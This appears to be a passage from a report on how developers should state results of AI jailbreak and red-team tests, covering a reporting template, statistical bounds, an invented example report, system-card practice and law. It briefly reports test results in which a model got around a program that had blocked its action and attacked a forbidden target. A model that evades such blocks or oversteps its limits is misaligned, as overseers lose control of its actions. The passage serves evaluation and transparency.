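Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and category of harm before using a test without failures as evidence that the model is safe. The fields fall into seven groups:

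| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Design | Category of harm and threat model; kind of procedure; what counts as one trial |
| Counts | Trials; failures; replies per prompt |
| Similarity between trials | Correlation; effective sample size |
| Bounds | Exact 95% upper bound; bound adjusted for similar prompts |
| Planning | Smallest difference the test was meant to detect; chance of detecting it |
| Strength of evidence | Standard of evidence and the reasons for it; success rate on a weak model; success rate on a sound model; how well one trial separates the two; likelihood ratio; strongest claim the test supports |
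| Reach | Distance from real use; consistency across rewordings; success of unfamiliar attacks; whether the harm may be too rare for any benchmark |

The "claims ladder" then converts the number of trials into a claim. Each entry is the number of independent prompts, all without a failure, that a claim requires:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
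| The failure rate has a 95% upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

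The columns are failure rates that a reader might worry about, and the evaluator can use them without knowing the true rate. A developer whose model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts can claim a tenfold shift if the reader is worried about a 1% failure rate, but only the upper bound of 1 in 174 if the reader is worried about 0.01%. Kaur thinks the first claim is stronger than anything in current system cards, so honest reporting would sometimes let developers claim more than they do now.

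The phrase "towards safety" can mislead, however, because the shifts in the ladder compare each rate with half that rate. A tenfold shift in the first column favours a rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but neither rate would be safe for a model that answers questions about nerve agents. A developer that uses the ladder should state both rates.

The reporting form also has a flaw that would hide the problem of similar prompts. Kaur's formula for the effective sample size needs the number of prompts that share a template, but the form uses the number of replies per prompt instead. If an evaluator wrote 520 prompts from 52 templates and took one reply to each, the form would give an effective sample size of 520, with no correction for the shared templates. Evaluators should report both the number of prompts per template and the number of replies per prompt.

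Neither paper's list includes over-refusal or the date of the test. Kaur's template also has no field for the grader's error rates or the model's settings, so it works best alongside Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations.

### Which fields are hard to fill in

Kaur says the template mostly requires reporting, with little new measurement. This is true of the counts, attempt budget, attack types, model version and date, which the evaluator needs to run the test anyway. Writing them down might take an hour.

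Reporting the grader's errors, over-refusal and the success rate on a weak model takes extra work, but the amount is predictable. Measuring the weak model's success rate requires running the whole test a second time, with that model as a positive control.

The success rate of attacks on a sound model is much harder to measure. Even if everyone agreed that some model was sound, attackers would rarely break it, so estimating the rate would take many campaigns. Most evaluators also can't measure how much their prompts differ from real attacks without a large public collection of them.

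Two fields are harder to fill in when a model does well. If no attack succeeds, the evaluator can't use the results to estimate the correlation between similar prompts or the share of successful attacks that the grader misses. FAR.AI had the second problem with Claude and GPT. An evaluator can use estimates from a weaker model, but should say so, because they may not apply to the model being tested. If nobody can estimate a field, writing "not measured" is better than leaving it blank, because a reader may assume a blank means that the evaluator checked and found nothing wrong.

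### A bad report and a better one

An invented developer has tested an invented model, Heron 2, and publishes this:

> We attacked Heron 2 more than 5,000 times to see whether it would assist with fraud. No harmful outputs observed.

A full report of the same test could read:

> From October 5 to 9, 2026, we tested the October 1 version of Heron 2 with its default system prompt and all filters on. The test simulates a fraudster with an ordinary paid account who copies known jailbreaks and gives up on a request after ten tries. We exempted the test account from suspension. Two fraud investigators wrote 600 requests from 60 outlines, ten per outline. Before seeing any replies, they agreed that a useful answer to any of the requests would break our policy. We used five kinds of attack (role play, rewording, translation, disguised text and false claims of authority) and tried each kind twice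 per request, for 6,000 attempts. We left out long conversations, images and instructions hidden in web pages. We counted a reply as harmful if it gave steps that a fraudster could use. Our automatic grader flagged 31 replies, but two people read all 31 and found none harmful, so the attacks succeeded on none of the 600 requests. The same attacks succeeded on 561 of the 600 against a version of Heron without safety training. The grader caught 90 of 100 harmful replies from that version, but we have not measured how many it misses on Heron 2. After allowing for similar requests and for successes that the grader may have missed, our 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.9% for requests like these and an attacker like this one. The test is too small to show whether the true rate is below 0.1%. Heron 2 also refused 38 of 400 harmless questions about fraud (9.5%, with a 95% interval of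 about 7% to 13%). Three specialists each spent another 20 hours attacking Heron 2 and adapting to its replies, and none got a harmful answer. Three others followed the same procedure against the version without safety training, and all succeeded. We have not measured how often this procedure breaks a sound model.

The 0.9% comes from three steps. If the 600 requests were independent, seeing no failures would give an upper bound of 0.50%. Some requests are similar, and allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between them, estimated from the weaker version, raises the bound to 0.71%. The grader caught 90 of 100 harmful replies, so its long-run rate could plausibly be as low as 82%, and dividing 0.71% by 0.82 gives about 0.87%.

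On Kaur's ladder, 600 independent requests would be enough for a tenfold shift at a rate of 1%, because they would produce a shift of about twentyfold. With the same correlation, the shift would fall to about eightfold, and the developer would have to settle for a lower rung.

The full version is about 300 words, but a press release could shorten it to one sentence: "Ten tries at each of 600 fraud requests produced no usable answer, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.9%." This sentence is hardly longer than the bad report, but it includes the number of tries per request, the number of requests and the uncertainty.

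### What developers publish now

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. None of the documents gave the information about similar prompts or repeated replies that a reader would need to interpret such a rate.

Recent system cards are better in some respects. For GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI gives 95% intervals and explains that earlier GPT models scored lower partly because programs wrote the attacks to break those models. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a second test, attackers adapted over several turns, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. OpenAI also discloses that both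 tests left out the filters that protect the real product.

The card's results for prompt injection show why readers need these details. In OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In Gray Swan's test of 1,810 selected attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. So one card contains failure rates of 0.21% and 8.5% for the same general kind of attack. The number of attempts can't explain the whole gap, because 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would produce at least one success only 3.1% of the time. The attacks, tasks or graders must differ too.

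Astra's failure rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. One likely reason is that OpenAI both trained and tested Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, so the model may have improved most against that kind of attack. Attack success rates after 15 attempts can also fall more slowly than rates for a single attempt, so training may not explain the whole difference. A reader who saw only the 99.79% figure would probably expect Astra to do better against other people's attacks than it did.

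In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a news report on the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 鲍 writes that both resisted attacks over several turns better than GPT-5.6 Sol did at every attempt budget OpenAI tested. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on choosing one budget. 鲍 also reports OpenAI's warning that more intelligent models increasingly recognise tests, and sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.

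The Astra card includes a caveat about results without failures, which the bad report on Heron 2 lacks. In one test, OpenAI checked whether the model would try to get around a second program that had just blocked an action. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the blocking program in 0.3% of runs. In another test, Astra never attacked a forbidden target that Sol attacked 55.4% of the time. OpenAI warns that neither result shows Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and on September 9 it revised the card to explain these limits more fully.

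The number of runs matters far more for the first result than for the second. Evaluators would need about 1,000 independent runs without a failure to put the upper bound on Astra's failure rate below 0.3%. But a model that attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of never attacking it in ten runs.

The same applies to percentages. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 200 requests, the 95% interval for Astra would run from about 87% to 95%, and with 2,000, from about 90% to 93%. The improvement over Sol would be clear either way, but a later model that scored 94% might be no better than Astra if the test had only 200 requests.

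OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that jailbreak resistance had got worse during development and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz approves of the plain reporting, but adds that similar scores can hide a decline because we should expect the tests to become more misleading over time. Changing which requests the models refuse also makes it more important to report over-refusal.

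Anthropic also included some unflattering results in its September card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a business that writes its own system prompt may see worse behaviour than the website's users do.

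Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Readers can judge that claim only if they know what counts as critical and how hard people looked. People can disagree about the definition. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak after the original Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. A definition published before the launch would have given outsiders a way to judge the dispute.

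### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The documentation must describe the evaluation results, including the criteria and metrics, but it is for regulators and need not be public. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations and for developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

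California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risks, so a company can publish a good one without reporting any attack success rates.

Neither Article 55 nor these state laws specify how to express a test result. A developer could write "no harmful outputs observed" without stating the number of prompts, the attempt budget or the grader's error rates in any standard form. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could compare published rates with the logs much more easily if developers recorded every attempt.

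Regulators could fix most of this by requiring the fields that are easy to fill in and accepting "not measured" for the rest. Requiring all 22 of Kaur's fields would be a mistake for now, because developers would have to guess some of them, and a guessed success rate on a sound model would make weak evidence look precise.

Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. This would stop a company from running ten tests and publishing the best three. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to check whether a test is large and varied enough to support the claim based on it.

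### Publishing the attacks

The best argument for publishing prompts is that other people find mistakes in them. Chu and colleagues published all 160 of their "harmful" requests, which allowed Chouldechova and colleagues to discover that many were harmless. If the requests had been secret, outsiders would have had to accept the success rates or reject them without evidence. Publication also lets small developers test their own models for free.

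A published jailbreak is useful to attackers and may keep working long after its discovery, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek. Delaying publication until the developer fixes the problem helps with closed models, but much less with open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded a model can keep using the old version. Publishing the prompts also spoils them as a test, since developers can train on them.

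Evaluators can publish some test prompts and withhold others. Base requests about political campaigning can be public, while detailed technical questions about chemical weapons should stay private, along with any jailbreak that still works. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold private test sets and control who can use them. An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file of private prompts, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the one from the original test.

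If the test requests are kept secret, though, a few approved auditors will miss mistakes that thousands of readers might have caught. Secrecy is easiest to justify for requests about weapons. It is hardest to justify on subjects where people disagree about what is harmful, because outside criticism of the requests is most valuable there.

### A single headline score

Few customers will read a whole system card. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5, and concluded that adversarial test results vary widely and can mislead businesses. If evaluators don't provide a summary, journalists and salespeople will write their own, probably by quoting the most striking percentage.

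An average can hide one weak domain. If attacks succeed on 1% of requests in each of four domains and 46% in a fifth, the average is 10%, the same as for a model with a 10% attack success rate in every domain.

Reporting the worst domain's result as the headline figure would fix this, but it would often exaggerate how bad that domain is. Suppose attacks on a model have a true success rate of 5% in each of ten domains, and the evaluators test 100 requests in each. There is about a 75% chance that at least one domain will show a rate of 8% or more by luck alone. Testing more domains would raise that chance, so a more thorough evaluator would make the same model appear less safe.

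The most useful short summary probably gives the results for the average and the worst domain, each with its counts, along with the attempt budget and the over-refusal rate. For the model with one weak domain, tested on 200 requests per domain, the summary would read: "With ten tries per request, attacks succeeded on 100 of 1,000 requests overall and 92 of 200 about self-harm. The model refused 30 of 500 harmless requests." A school would know from this summary to look for another model, but not from the 10% average alone.
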